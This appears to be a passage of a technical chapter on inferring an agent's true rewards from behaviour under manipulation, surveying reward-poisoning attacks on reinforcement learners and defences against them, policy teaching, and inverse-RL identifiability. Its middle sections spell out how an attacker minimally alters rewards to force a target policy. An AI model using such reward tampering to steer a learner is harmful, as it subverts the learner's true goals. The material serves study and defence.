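In the app, the only constraint is that the office score must exceed the home score by at least 1. The shortest path from (8, 2) to the boundary of this constraint is perpendicular to it, so the firm lowers the home score and raises the office score by the same amount, to 4.5 and 5.5. This step has length √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 4.9, whereas changing only one score would take a step of 7.

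The model assumes that the agent visits every state whatever policy it follows. Without this assumption, the attacker might be unable to make π the only best policy, because the agent's choice in a state it never reaches doesn't affect its score. The employee example from the earlier sections doesn't satisfy this assumption, because she is never tired if she starts rested and always stays at home.

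### The true rewards that fit the signal

The agent has to reverse the projection. If the attacker ended up in the middle of a flat boundary, he must have come from directly opposite, though the agent can't tell from how far away. If he ended up in a corner where several boundaries meet, he could have come from anywhere in a wedge. The optimality conditions for the attacker's problem make this exact. A true reward function R leads to the signal R̂ if and only if

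R = R̂ + Σ α(s, a) u(s, a), with every α(s, a) ≥ 0,

where the sum covers only the constraints that bind, meaning those that R̂ satisfies with nothing to spare. A constraint that R̂ satisfies with room to spare can't have held the attacker back, so it can't explain why he moved.

For the app, u is (1, −1), since a deviation means one more home day and one fewer office day. The true scores must therefore have the form

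(4.5 + α, 5.5 − α), with α ≥ 0.

The actual scores, 8 and 2, correspond to α = 3.5. The employee can recover the sum of the two scores exactly, but she learns only one thing about their difference, which is that the office is better by at most 1 and could be far worse. Her preferences don't depend on the sum, so this bound is all she learns about them.

Any attack of this kind leaves part of the reward function unchanged. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S| · |A| rewards but only |S| · (|A| − 1) constraints, so at least |S| independent combinations of rewards stay the same. The total of all the rewards is always one of them, because the time shares of any policy add up to 1 and the entries of each u therefore add up to 0.

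If no constraint binds, every α is zero and the signal is genuine, so tampering is possible only if the smallest visible gap between π and a deviation is exactly ε. Suppose the app had shown 4 for home and 6 for the office. An employee who knew that the firm used a margin of 1 could be sure that nobody had altered these scores, since the firm would have stopped when the gap reached 1. A gap of exactly 1 could also arise without tampering, if the true scores happened to be 4.5 and 5.5. But if the employee had started out thinking every pair of scores between 0 and 10 equally likely, seeing that gap would make her practically certain that the firm had interfered.

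With more actions, the agent can learn more about its preferences. Banihashem and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has one state and seven actions. The attacker wants it to take an action worth 3, while two others are worth 10 and 9. With a margin of 1, he raises the 3 to 8 and lowers both of the others to 7. The agent sees two actions tied for second place, exactly 1 behind the first, and infers that the three true rewards are

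7 + α₁, 8 − α₁ − α₂ and 7 + α₂.

It knows the exact rewards of the other four actions. All are below 7, so it can also rule out each of them as the true best action.

### The best policy in the worst case

The agent now has to choose a policy without knowing which of the compatible reward functions is the true one. Banihashem and colleagues have it choose the policy whose lowest possible true score is highest. The true score of a policy with time shares ψ is

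ψ · R = ψ · R̂ + Σ α(s, a) [u(s, a) · ψ].

If u(s, a) · ψ is negative for some binding constraint, a large enough α can make the true score arbitrarily low. If it is never negative, the worst case is that every α is zero, and the true score then equals the visible one. The agent should therefore choose the policy with the highest visible score among those for which u(s, a) · ψ is at least zero for every binding constraint. This is a linear program in the time shares, and it always has a solution because a policy that never takes the attacker's preferred action meets all the conditions.

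Suppose the employee stays at home on a share p of days. Her average true score is

4.5p + 5.5(1 − p) + α(2p − 1).

If p is less than 1/2, there is no limit to how low her average could be. If p is at least 1/2, her average is at least 5.5 − p, which is highest at p = 1/2. So she should split her days evenly, which gives her an average of 5 whatever the value of α. This is because an even split earns half the sum of the scores, and the firm's tampering didn't change that sum.

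More generally, if the agent's actions don't affect the next state, its best defence in each state is to choose with equal probability among the attacker's preferred action and the actions tied with it at the margin. The agent with seven actions picks each of the top three a third of the time and gets 22/3, or about 7.3, compared with 3 without the defence.

The defence has two kinds of guarantee. The first is that its true score is never below its visible score, so the agent can calculate in advance the minimum true score it will get. An agent that follows the tampered rewards has no such minimum.

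The second guarantee concerns how much the agent loses compared with its natural policy. Write L for the loss without a defence, L_D for the loss with it, and L̂ for the amount by which the defence appears worse than π under the tampered rewards. Let x be the largest change that a single deviation from π makes to the share of time spent in any state, divided by the square of the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. If x is at most 1, then L_D is no greater than the larger of

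L̂ and [(1 + 2x)/(2 + x)] (L + ε) + L̂ − ε.

The fraction is 1/2 if actions don't affect the next state, and it rises to 1 as x rises to 1. For the employee, L is 6, ε is 1 and L̂ is 0.5, so the bound is 3.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 3. Her actual loss is also 3, since she gets 5 instead of 8.

No defence can guarantee much better than halving the loss. The attacker lowers the reward for a good action and raises it for a bad one, by equal amounts if he has to lower only one good action. An agent that avoids the bad action undoes half the damage. To undo the other half, it would have to identify the good action, but if a hundred actions tie for second place, any of them could be the good one. The second guarantee also requires that actions have only a modest effect on which states the agent reaches. Banihashem and colleagues show that in some other environments the defence can lose more than the attacker's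 own policy would, although the first guarantee still holds.

Planning for the worst case can be too cautious. If the employee is nearly certain of tampering, α is probably not close to zero, and a home day is worth 4.5 + α. She should stay at home every day if she expects α to average more than 0.5. For example, if she thinks α is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, home is worth 9.5 to her on average and the office 0.5. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge that their defence leaves out such prior beliefs and suggest that a Bayesian approach could improve it.

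### When the agent doesn't know the margin

An agent that doesn't know ε can assume an upper limit for it. It then finds the smallest visible gap between π and any deviation. If the gap is within the limit, the agent treats it as the margin and applies the same defence as before. Otherwise, it treats the signal as the true reward.

When the attacker has altered the rewards and the limit is high enough, the smallest gap equals the true margin, so the agent chooses the same policy, with the same guarantees, as if it had known ε. If the limit is below the true margin, the agent follows the attacker's policy and the defence doesn't help. A limit that is too high hurts the agent only when the signal is genuine. The table gives the results for an employee who sees scores of 4.5 and 5.5.

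| True scores (home, office) | Limit she assumes | What she does | Average true score | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 2 | Splits her days evenly | 5 | 8 |
| 8, 2 | 0.5 | Office every day | 2 | 8 |
| 4.5, 5.5 | 2 | Splits her days evenly | 5 | 5.5 |
| 4.5, 5.5 | 0.5 | Office every day | 5.5 | 5.5 |

She loses only 0.5 from a false alarm here, but she can lose much more if she sets no limit on the margin she suspects. If the app truthfully showed 0 for home and 10 for the office, she would suspect a margin of 10, split her days and lose 5 a day. But a limit lets the firm get around the defence. If it knew that she assumed a margin of at most 2, it could use a margin of 3 and show her 3.5 and 6.5, though it would have to change each score by 4.5 instead of 3.5.

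### Experiments

Banihashem and colleagues first tested the defence on a chain of four states, in which the agent can move left or right and goes where it intended 90 per cent of the time. The two middle states have a reward of 0.5, the left end has −2.5 and the right end has −0.5. Without an attack, the agent moves back and forth between the middle states, for a true score of 0.34. The attacker wants it to go right in every state, which would lower its true score to −0.42. To achieve this, the attacker changes only four of the eight rewards, and all eight still add up to −4. The defence policy goes right in three states but left 94 per cent of the time in the third state. Its true score is 0.03, the same as its visible score, so it recovers about three fifths of what the agent would have lost.

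In a navigation task with nine states, the natural policy scores 0.45 and the attacker's policy scores −0.26. In a grid with 18 states, they score −0.70 and −1.75. In both tasks, the defence does much better than the attacker's policy as long as the assumed limit is at least the true margin.

The defence relies on finding gaps exactly equal to the margin, so Banihashem and colleagues tested it with random noise added to the rewards. Noise added before the attack did little harm, because the attacker still made the gaps exact. Noise added afterwards did more, because it blurred the gaps and the agent missed some of the binding constraints. The agent can allow for this by accepting gaps roughly equal to the margin. It then performs better with noise but worse without it, because it treats some actions the attacker never touched as altered. On average over 100 runs, the defence still beat having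 no defence at every noise level tested.

### How the attacker measures his changes

The compatible set also depends on what the attacker tries to minimise, which so far has been the sum of squared changes. In the journal version of the paper, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) consider other measures. If the attacker doesn't care about the size of his changes, any reward function could be the true one, and no policy has a guaranteed score. So the agent can infer something from the tampered rewards only because the attacker wants to keep his changes small.

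Suppose that the firm minimises the sum of its changes instead of the sum of their squares. Starting from (8, 2), it needs changes that add up to 7 and can divide them between the two scores in any way. An employee who sees 4.5 and 5.5 can then infer only that home is truly worth at least 4.5 and the office at most 5.5. She no longer knows the sum of the true scores. Since the office's true score could be arbitrarily low, she should stay at home every day, which guarantees her at least 4.5.

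If only the largest change matters to the attacker, there may be no guarantee. If three actions are tied for second place, then for any number z, one of the three could truly be better than it looks by z while every other action, including the attacker's favourite, is worse than it looks by z. To be safe whichever of the three is the good one, the agent would have to take each of them at least half the time, which is impossible.

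An agent can still protect itself even if it knows only that the attacker uses some measure in the same family, other than the largest change. Banihashem and colleagues prove that any policy that never takes the attacker's preferred action has a true score at least as high as its visible one. But finding the policy with the best guarantee is NP-hard in this case.

### An observer who sees only the policy

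If the employee trusts the app, the attack always succeeds, so the manipulation map is constant and an outsider who sees only her attendance learns nothing about her preferences. If he could also see the scores, he could at least work out the bound.

If the employee defends herself, her behaviour becomes informative again. Suppose she and the outsider both know the firm's margin of 1. If the office is truly better by more than 1, the firm has no reason to alter the scores, no constraint binds, and she goes to the office every day. In all other cases she splits her days evenly. If the outsider sees an even split, he can infer that the office is at most 1 better for her, just as she inferred from the app. In the case with seven actions, he would also see which two actions she mixed with the attacker's favourite, and could conclude that one of these three was truly the best.

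### If the agent doesn't know the attacker's rule

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, object that it is unrealistic to assume victims know the attacker's exact algorithm. An attacker could even lie about the algorithm to lure the victim into a policy that suits the attacker. They also claim that nobody can compute Banihashem and colleagues' defence efficiently, but this seems wrong for the attack described above. The defence is a linear program, and a laptop solved it for a chain of 100 states in under two seconds.

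McMahan and colleagues assume instead that the victim knows which manipulations are feasible for the attacker. The attacker may be able to move the victim to another state, falsify what it observes, override its actions or alter its rewards, each within known limits. The victim commits to a policy first, choosing the one that does best against the attacker's best response. If the attacker can falsify observations, finding even an approximate solution to the victim's problem is NP-hard. If he can't, and the victim sees the true state and has a fixed number of steps, McMahan and colleagues can compute the best defence efficiently by working backwards from the last step.

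The method was tested on a grid of 100 cells, where the victim has 20 steps to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The attacker can act only in two corner regions. Without an attack, the ordinary best policy has a value of 3. This falls to −100 if the attacker falsifies the victim's position, to 0 if it moves the victim, and to −160 if it overrides the victim's actions. The defence policy follows a path between the two regions and keeps the full value of 3, but only because the victim knows where the attacker can act.

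This method doesn't recover the true rewards. McMahan and colleagues count any change the attacker makes to a reward as part of the victim's actual payoff, so their model has no hidden reward function to infer. Knowing the attacker's limits can still help with inference. If the employee knows only that the firm can change each score by at most 4, she can infer from the scores of 4.5 for home and 5.5 for the office that home is truly worth between 0.5 and 8.5 and the office between 1.5 and 9.5. She can't tell which is better, or even whether they differ by at most 1. If she also knows that the firm minimises the sum of squared changes, she can infer that home is worth between 4.5 and 8.5 and that the two values add up to 10.

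A defender that doesn't know the attacker's rule also can't easily make up for that with experience. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, study a game of many rounds in which the rewards change and the attacker adjusts his margin each time. The defender knows the rule but has to guess the margin, and it learns its policy's score after each round. It can learn to guess well enough that its total shortfall, compared with the best fixed guess, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Nika and colleagues prove that the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if the defender ignores the tampered signal and learns only from past true rewards. The same can happen if it uses the signal but doesn't know which of two rules the attacker is following.

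In their version of the navigation task, the defender that knew the rule had to choose among 20 possible margins, while a learner that ignored the signal had to choose among all 512 policies. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner began to catch up only very late.

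## Combining observations made under different incentives or distortions

A recruiter who sees an employee working at home can't tell whether she is Ann or Beth, because both have the same natural policy. If he sees her come in for a bonus of 1 per office day, he can't tell whether she is Ann or Carol. But if he sees her at home before the bonus is offered and in the office once it is, she must be Ann.

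| Employee | No bonus | Bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Home | Office |
| Beth | Home | Home |
| Carol | Office | Office |

More generally, suppose the observer sees a target under n manipulations with known maps m₁, …, mₙ, and the target follows the policies π₁, …, πₙ. Each observation has its own compatible set. The true reward function belongs to all of them, so it lies in their intersection:

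C₁(π₁) ∩ … ∩ Cₙ(πₙ) = {R : m₁(R) = π₁, …, mₙ(R) = πₙ}.

Another observation can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. Combining observations also relaxes the earlier limit, since one map into four policies can separate at most four reward functions, but two such maps can separate up to 16. If the maps involve chance, the observer multiplies the probabilities P(π₁|R), …, P(πₙ|R) instead, as long as the chance events are independent.

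The intersection can also be empty. None of the three employees would work in the office without a bonus but at home with one. A recruiter who saw someone do this would know that at least one of his assumptions was wrong. The employee might not be on his list, he might have misunderstood the bonus, or her preferences might have changed.

### Distorted rankings

Economists face the same problem when someone's choices vary with circumstances that shouldn't matter to her. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, model this with a distortion function D, a manipulation map that allows several outcomes. D maps each preference ordering to the set of orderings that a person with those preferences might display. A preference ordering fits the data if every observed ordering is in the set D assigns to it.

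In one of their examples, a person ranks a left party L, a centre party C and a right party R. She gives the order L, C, R on one occasion and C, R, L on another. The observer assumes that her errors can swap two parties only if they are neighbours in her true ranking. If her true ranking is C, L, R, for instance, she might report C, L, R or L, C, R or C, R, L, but she would never put R above C.

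Her first answer fits three true rankings: L, C, R; C, L, R; and L, R, C. Her second fits C, R, L; R, C, L; and C, L, R. Only C, L, R fits both, although she never reported it. A quicker way to see this is that small errors can't put a party two places above one she really prefers. She put L two places above R in her first answer and C two places above L in her second, so she must prefer C to L and L to R.

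Rubinstein and Salant prove that the observer can identify the whole ranking under small errors if and only if, for every pair of options, either a third option is between them in some report, or a third option is above both in one report and below both in another.

Rubinstein and Salant show that an ordering shared by all the reports can still be wrong, so a welfare criterion that relies on such agreement, like the one Bernheim and Rangel proposed, can give the wrong answer. Suppose someone reports c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another, and that whenever she reverses two options, she also reverses everything between them. Both reports put b above a. Since c and d change places, one of the reports must have them in the wrong order, and that report has also reversed any options that truly lie between them. The only true rankings that fit both reports are therefore c, a, b, d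 and d, a, b, c, which both put a above b.

The observer can often learn more if he knows which distortion applied on each occasion. For example, a website may highlight some products, which makes them more attractive but never less. If a customer picks a product that isn't highlighted, she prefers it to the others on offer. If she picks a highlighted one, the highlighting may be the reason. An observer comparing two products should therefore look for cases where the website highlighted the one she rejected.

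Known distortions can also show how strong a preference is. Rubinstein and Salant describe a consumer who multiplies the utility of each product by the number of advertisements she has seen for it, and buys the product with the largest result. If she chooses product A after seeing two advertisements for A and three for B, A's utility is more than 1.5 times B's. If she switches to B after seeing one advertisement for A and two for B, A's utility is also less than twice B's.

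### Guessing a reward and testing the guess

A manipulator doesn't have to wait for informative circumstances to arise. Zhang and Parkes propose that he create them, in a method they call active indirect elicitation. He wants the target to follow a particular policy but doesn't know its reward function, and they assume that he can't simply ask. He proceeds as follows:

1. He observes the natural policy and finds the reward functions, within known bounds, that make it optimal.
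2. He keeps those for which some affordable payments would make the policy he wants strictly best.
3. He guesses one of the remaining reward functions and works out payments that would succeed if the guess were right.
4. He offers these payments and observes the target's response.
5. If the target follows the policy he wants, he stops. Otherwise, he discards the reward functions that don't fit the response and returns to step 3.

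If no reward functions remain, no affordable payments can induce the policy.

A reward function fits the target's response π′ if π′ is optimal for that reward plus the payments. The manipulator can check this with the linear inequalities he used to calculate the payments, replacing his desired policy with π′ and setting the margin to zero. A guess at the reward that failed to produce the desired policy always violates at least one of these inequalities, because a target with that reward would have followed the desired policy.

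In the office example, suppose the manager sees an employee working at home and knows that each office day costs her at most 3. He guesses 1.5 and offers a bonus slightly above that. If she is Ann, whose cost is 0.8, she accepts and he stops. If she is Beth, whose cost is 2, she refuses, so he raises his guess to 2.25 and she accepts the larger bonus.

The manager has learned only that the cost is at most about 1.5 for Ann and between about 1.5 and 2.25 for Beth. He has no reason to narrow these ranges, since both employees now do what he wants. Zhang and Parkes's method likewise stops as soon as the target complies, even if its last guess was wrong. A recruiter who saw all the offers and answers would end up with the same ranges.

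### How many guesses it takes

Zhang and Parkes prove that the method ends after a finite number of rounds, however the manipulator chooses among the remaining reward functions. This is because his payments must make the wanted policy best by a margin ε, so if a guess fails, reward functions very close to it must be wrong too. Each failure therefore removes a small region around the guess.

This argument alone gives a very weak bound, the number of cubes of side δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ) needed to cover the possible reward functions. With two states, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and rewards no larger than 10 in size, Zhang and Parkes's formula for this number, (R_max/δ)^|S|, gives more than 3 million.

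The manipulator can do much better by guessing the centroid of the remaining set, which is the average of all its members. Any flat cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37 per cent, on each side. A failed guess therefore removes at least 37 per cent of the remaining possibilities, and the number of rounds is at most

|S| log_b(R_max/δ), with b = 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58.

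In the two-state example, this is about 33. This is called logarithmic convergence because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of cubes.

*Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives conditions for logarithmic convergence and a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves it with arbitrarily high probability. It also extends the method to cases where the manipulator sees only part of the target's behaviour or cares about only part of its policy.

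*A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes) gives conditions under which the same result holds for other changes to the environment. The remaining set must be convex in every round, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. If the set came in separate pieces, its centroid might lie outside all of them, and a failed guess might rule out very little. For payments to an optimal target, the set is convex because linear inequalities define it. Convexity can fail for other changes because the rewards for which some permitted change would work needn't form a convex set. The manipulator must also choose changes that would still work if his guess were slightly wrong, and the true reward function must not lie at the edge of the set he starts with.

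Finding the exact centroid is computationally very hard, but the average of a random sample from the set works almost as well. Zhang and Parkes also offer a faster rule, in which the manipulator solves only a linear program to pick a guess far from the edges of the remaining set and payments that would work by a wide margin if the guess were right. In their simulations of an advertising network, an advertiser wanted a publisher to arrange a website's links in a certain way. The advertiser needed about 10 rounds on average in problems with up to 100 states, while the formula above gives an upper limit of more than 1,600 for the same values of γ, ε and R_max.

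### What different tasks identify

An observer who cares about the reward itself can keep experimenting after the target complies. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies how much he can learn this way. In its model, a person has her own fixed reward for each state, and each task adds a known reward. She acts optimally for the sum. Adding a constant to her own rewards never changes her behaviour, but any other difference in them changes it in some task.

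A few well-chosen tasks are enough to identify her own rewards up to that constant. Amin, Jiang and Singh use an environment with a reference state that she can never leave, whose reward they set to 0. In every other state, she can either stay forever or move to the reference state. She stays if her own reward for the state plus the task reward is positive. The observer can therefore choose a number for each state and find out, for all states at once, whether her own reward is above or below it.

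He then halves the range of possible rewards with each task. For example, if she stays in a state when the task reward is 0, leaves when it is −0.5 and stays when it is −0.25, her own reward for that state is between 0.25 and 0.5. If her rewards all lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find each one to within 0.01, however many states there are.

An observer who can choose the task rewards but not the environment may learn much less. If the person's actions don't affect which states she visits, no task reward can reveal her preferences. To identify her rewards up to a constant, the observer needs an environment where different policies would lead her to spend sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. Amin and colleagues define a score for this variety and prove a bound on the observer's error that is inversely proportional to that score.

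Sometimes the observer can't choose the tasks. For this case, Amin and colleagues have him predict the person's policy in each new task, and show him the right policy only when his prediction would earn her over ε less reward. He keeps an ellipsoid of possible reward functions and predicts from the one at its centre. Each bad prediction lets him cut the ellipsoid through the centre and replace it with a smaller one. He makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)) bad predictions, whatever the tasks, where d is the number of unknown rewards. This bound doesn't guarantee that he will identify the reward.

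### What different environments and discount rates identify

The observer can also use changes in the environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider targets that follow the maximal-causal-entropy model, which maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. The size of this bonus depends on a known number λ. For any function v that gives a number to each state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π and has v as its value function:

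R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′), summed over s′.

One observation therefore leaves one free number for each state. If the observer observes the target again under different transition probabilities or a different discount factor, the result is a second formula for the same R, with a second unknown value function. Setting the two formulas equal gives |S| · |A| equations in 2|S| unknowns. If these equations determine one of the value functions up to a constant, they determine the reward up to a constant too.

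Suppose Ann follows this model with λ = 1. Without the shuttle bus, she goes to the office on 31 per cent of days, and the logarithm of the ratio of office to home days is −0.8. With the bus, office days no longer tire her, so she goes in on 73 per cent of days and the logarithm is 1. Her choice no longer affects her next morning, so the reward for an office day must be 1 higher than for a home day. The bus raises the logarithm by 1.8, which is the discounted loss from waking up tired, so the loss before discounting is 1.8/0.9 = 2. Together with her choices on tired mornings, this lets the recruiter recover her rewards (2, 3, 0, 1) up to a constant. He can also rule out the possibility that she simply dislikes the office by 0.8, because then the bus would not change her choices.

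A change in Ann's patience would also work. If her discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.5 without the bus, the logarithm would rise from −0.8 to 0, and the recruiter could again work out that a tired morning lowers her reward by 2. But if her actions never affected how she felt the next morning, no change in the discount factor would show how much she minds being tired.

The two environments also have to differ enough for the observer to measure the effect. Suppose the bus only reduced the chance of a tired morning after an office day from 100 to 95 per cent. The logarithm would rise from −0.8 to −0.71. If the recruiter misjudged either logarithm by 0.02, his estimate of the penalty for a tired morning would be off by more than a fifth. Cao and colleagues point out that this sensitivity matters in practice because estimates of the policies contain errors.

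A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Suppose Ann is leaving the firm and won't care how she feels after she leaves. She goes in with probability 73 per cent on her last day and 31 per cent on the day before, the same two figures as in the bus example. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a known deadline can identify an unchanging reward up to a constant, if the observer knows what the final state is worth and the target's actions affect the future in sufficiently varied ways.

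How much the observer can identify still depends on the model of the target's behaviour. Cao and colleagues note that Amin and Singh's earlier work on optimal targets in several environments leaves a constant and the scale of the rewards undetermined. Known task rewards fix the scale for an optimal target. If the target follows the entropy model, the observer can infer the scale from how often the target departs from its best action.

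### Choosing environments and incentives that separate targets

When observations are hard to obtain, the observer should choose the environment from which he will learn most about the reward. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that he first find, for each environment, the policy with the smallest expected loss under his current beliefs, compared with what he could achieve if he knew the reward. He then picks the environment in which this smallest loss is largest.

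Suppose a recruiter has seen an employee at home and thinks she is equally likely to be Ann or Beth. In the present environment, he can safely keep her at home, so his expected loss is 0. With the shuttle bus, Ann would lose 10 if he kept her at home, and Beth would lose 20 if he sent her to the office. His better choice is to keep her at home, for an expected loss of 5. Under the rule, he should therefore observe her with the bus, where Ann and Beth also behave differently.

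An observer who follows this rule doesn't waste demonstrations on rewards that would never affect a decision. In one experiment, a person walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. An observer who saw the same maze repeatedly would learn about only one goal. With three mazes chosen by the rule, Kleine Buening and colleagues found all three goals and most of the lava.

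Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for a related method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They measure how informative an environment is by how strongly the target's policy there responds to small changes in its reward. This measure depends on the unknown reward, so the observer first cycles through all the available environments to roughly estimate it. He then always picks the environment that adds the most information to what he already has.

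After n rounds, the loss from using the estimated reward in any available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In a new environment, some loss may remain however long the observer continues, because the target's behaviour there may depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. In experiments, Villin and colleagues' method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than rival methods. Their main results assume that the observer knows how random the target's choices are. If the observer is wrong, an additional error remains.

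Payments can be designed for the same purpose. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to writing an exam that separates students of different ability. A leader offers every follower the same payments and tries to make different types of follower behave as differently as possible while keeping the cost down. The types can differ in their rewards, their discount factors or the effects of their actions.

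Larger bonuses don't always make the types easier to tell apart. Suppose Ann and Beth are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Without a bonus, Ann goes to the office on 31 per cent of days and Beth on 12 per cent. A bonus of 1.4 raises these figures to 65 and 35 per cent, the widest gap any bonus can produce. With a bonus of 5, the figures are 99 and 95 per cent, and the recruiter would need many more days to tell Ann and Beth apart than with no bonus.

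Wei and colleagues measure the difference between two types by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which indicates how quickly an observer could tell their behaviour apart. If the leader observes the followers imperfectly, he instead minimises his remaining uncertainty about the type plus the weighted cost of the payments. This goal can lead him to offer payments that Zhang and Parkes's manipulator would not. For example, a bonus that brings everyone into the office would satisfy a manager who wants it full, but it wouldn't help a leader tell the types apart, because he needs some people to refuse.

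### Redundant observations and changing rewards

Repeating a manipulation that produces the same policy for every reward never narrows the set of possible rewards, because each repetition yields the same set, and intersecting a set with itself leaves it unchanged.

Different manipulations can be redundant too. A recruiter trying to tell which of the three employees he is dealing with learns nothing from a bonus of 1.5 that he hasn't already learned from a bonus of 1, since Ann and Carol come in and Beth stays at home in both cases. The same can happen with tampered signals. In the previous section, the employee's app showed 4.5 for home and 5.5 for the office when the firm used a margin of 1, and it would have shown 3.5 and 6.5 with a margin of 3. Every pair of true scores that fits the first signal also fits the second, so she would learn no more from both than from the first alone. But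 a firm that wanted home to score higher by a margin of 1 would have left the true scores of 8 and 2 unchanged. If she knew its rule, she could tell that these scores were genuine.

Rubinstein and Salant give a similar example with choices. A person looks through options in alphabetical order and takes the first that is good enough. If none is, she takes the best of them. Her standards vary from day to day. On Mondays her choices follow the order c, a, b, and on Fridays a, c, b. On Mondays she passes over a and b for c, so neither is good enough, and she chooses between them by her true preferences. Monday's choices therefore reveal the whole ranking c, a, b. Friday's choices add nothing, because she may take a before c only because it comes first.

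All these methods require the target's reward to stay the same across observations. If it changes, the sets of rewards compatible with each observation may have no member in common, in which case the observer can tell that something is wrong. But the sets can also overlap and give a wrong answer. Suppose an employee would work a day in the office for a bonus of at least 2, so she refuses a bonus of 1. After a year of team lunches, she would do it for only 0.8, and she accepts a bonus of 1.5. A recruiter who combines the two observations will conclude that the smallest bonus she would accept is between 1 and 1.5, which is wrong for both dates.

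Zhang and Parkes expect their method to work despite small changes in the reward. But the manipulation can cause a larger change, for example if a bonus brings an employee into the office often enough for her to start liking it. The observer could check for this by withdrawing the bonus and seeing whether she returns to her natural policy. If she keeps coming in, he should treat the observations from before and after the bonus as evidence about two different reward functions.

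## Inference when the manipulation is not fully known

Ward is right that the mere possibility of manipulation can hide a target's reward, and a small calculation shows how far. Suppose a target is equally likely to have reward function X or Y, and the two have different natural policies. With probability q, a manipulator forces the target to follow X's policy; otherwise the target follows its own. For example, X could be Carol's reward function, Y Beth's, and the manipulator a manager who orders everyone into the office.

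A target with reward X always follows X's policy, while a target with reward Y follows it with probability q. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees X's policy should give X a probability of 1/(1 + q). An observer who sees Y's policy can be certain that the reward is Y.

| Probability of manipulation, q | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of X after seeing X's policy | 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
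| Average information, in bits | 1 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0 |

Ward is right that the possibility of manipulation can do damage even when no manipulation takes place. If q is 0.5 and Carol comes in on her own, the recruiter still can't assign the truth a probability above 0.67. But the recruiter learns something from her coming in unless q is 1.

If the observer doesn't know q, he can say only that the probability of X is between 0.5 and 1. If he has beliefs about q, he can use its average. For instance, if he considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the average is 0.5 and the probability of X is again 0.67.

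Watching for longer helps only if the manipulator decides afresh each time. With q = 0.5, five weeks in the office would then raise the probability of Carol to 0.97, because the manager would have had to intervene five weeks in a row to produce the same behavior from Beth. If the manager intervenes either every week or never, the probability stays at 0.67, because every week has the same cause.

The recruiter might also try to estimate q from the attendance of the whole staff. If he knows that half the staff are like Carol and half like Beth, and he sees 75 per cent of them in the office, he can work out that q is 0.5. But if he doesn't know the mix, the same attendance could mean that three quarters are like Carol and that nobody has a manager.

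In Ward's theorem the manipulator can force any policy he likes. Suppose that the manager, when there is one, is equally likely to order people into the office or to send them home. Then the compatible set contains both Carol and Beth whatever the observer sees. An observer who reasons only about what is possible therefore learns nothing, as Ward claims, but one who uses probabilities still learns something. With q = 0.5, seeing the employee in the office makes it three times as likely that she is Carol as that she is Beth.

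### Behaviour that fits any explanation

In these examples, the observer knew what the manipulator would do if there was one. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what he can infer if he knows nothing about the planner, the function that turns a person's reward into a policy. It covers everything between her reward and her behaviour, including her mistakes and any manipulation by others. As we saw, for any reward function and any policy, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

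More observations don't solve this problem, because the policy already describes what the person would do in every situation, including when somebody pressures or deceives her, and it still fits every reward. Combining observations worked in the previous section because the observer knew how each manipulation turned rewards into behaviour.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, where an explanation is a planner together with a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They construct three trivial explanations for any policy. The last column of the table applies them to an employee who is always in the office.

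| Planner | Reward | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | A manager orders everyone in, and she doesn't care where she works |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others | Nobody interferes, and she likes the office |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others | A manager always makes her do what she likes least, and she hates the office |

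All three explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward gives the policy, so a program that produces the explanation needs only a short addition to produce the policy. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy, and a few lines of code can turn the policy into any of the three.

If a planner and a reward fit the policy, the reversed reward also fits it when paired with a planner that reverses whatever reward it receives. This second explanation takes only slightly more code than the first, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

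The true explanation is probably much more complex than the trivial ones because it has to describe a person's biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this qualitatively and present it as a conjecture. Their result also depends on the programming language. Someone who already knew the true explanation could design a language in which it is a single character.

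Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the trivial explanations among the best. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other explanations, just as bad, would meet this requirement because their complexity is split between the two parts.

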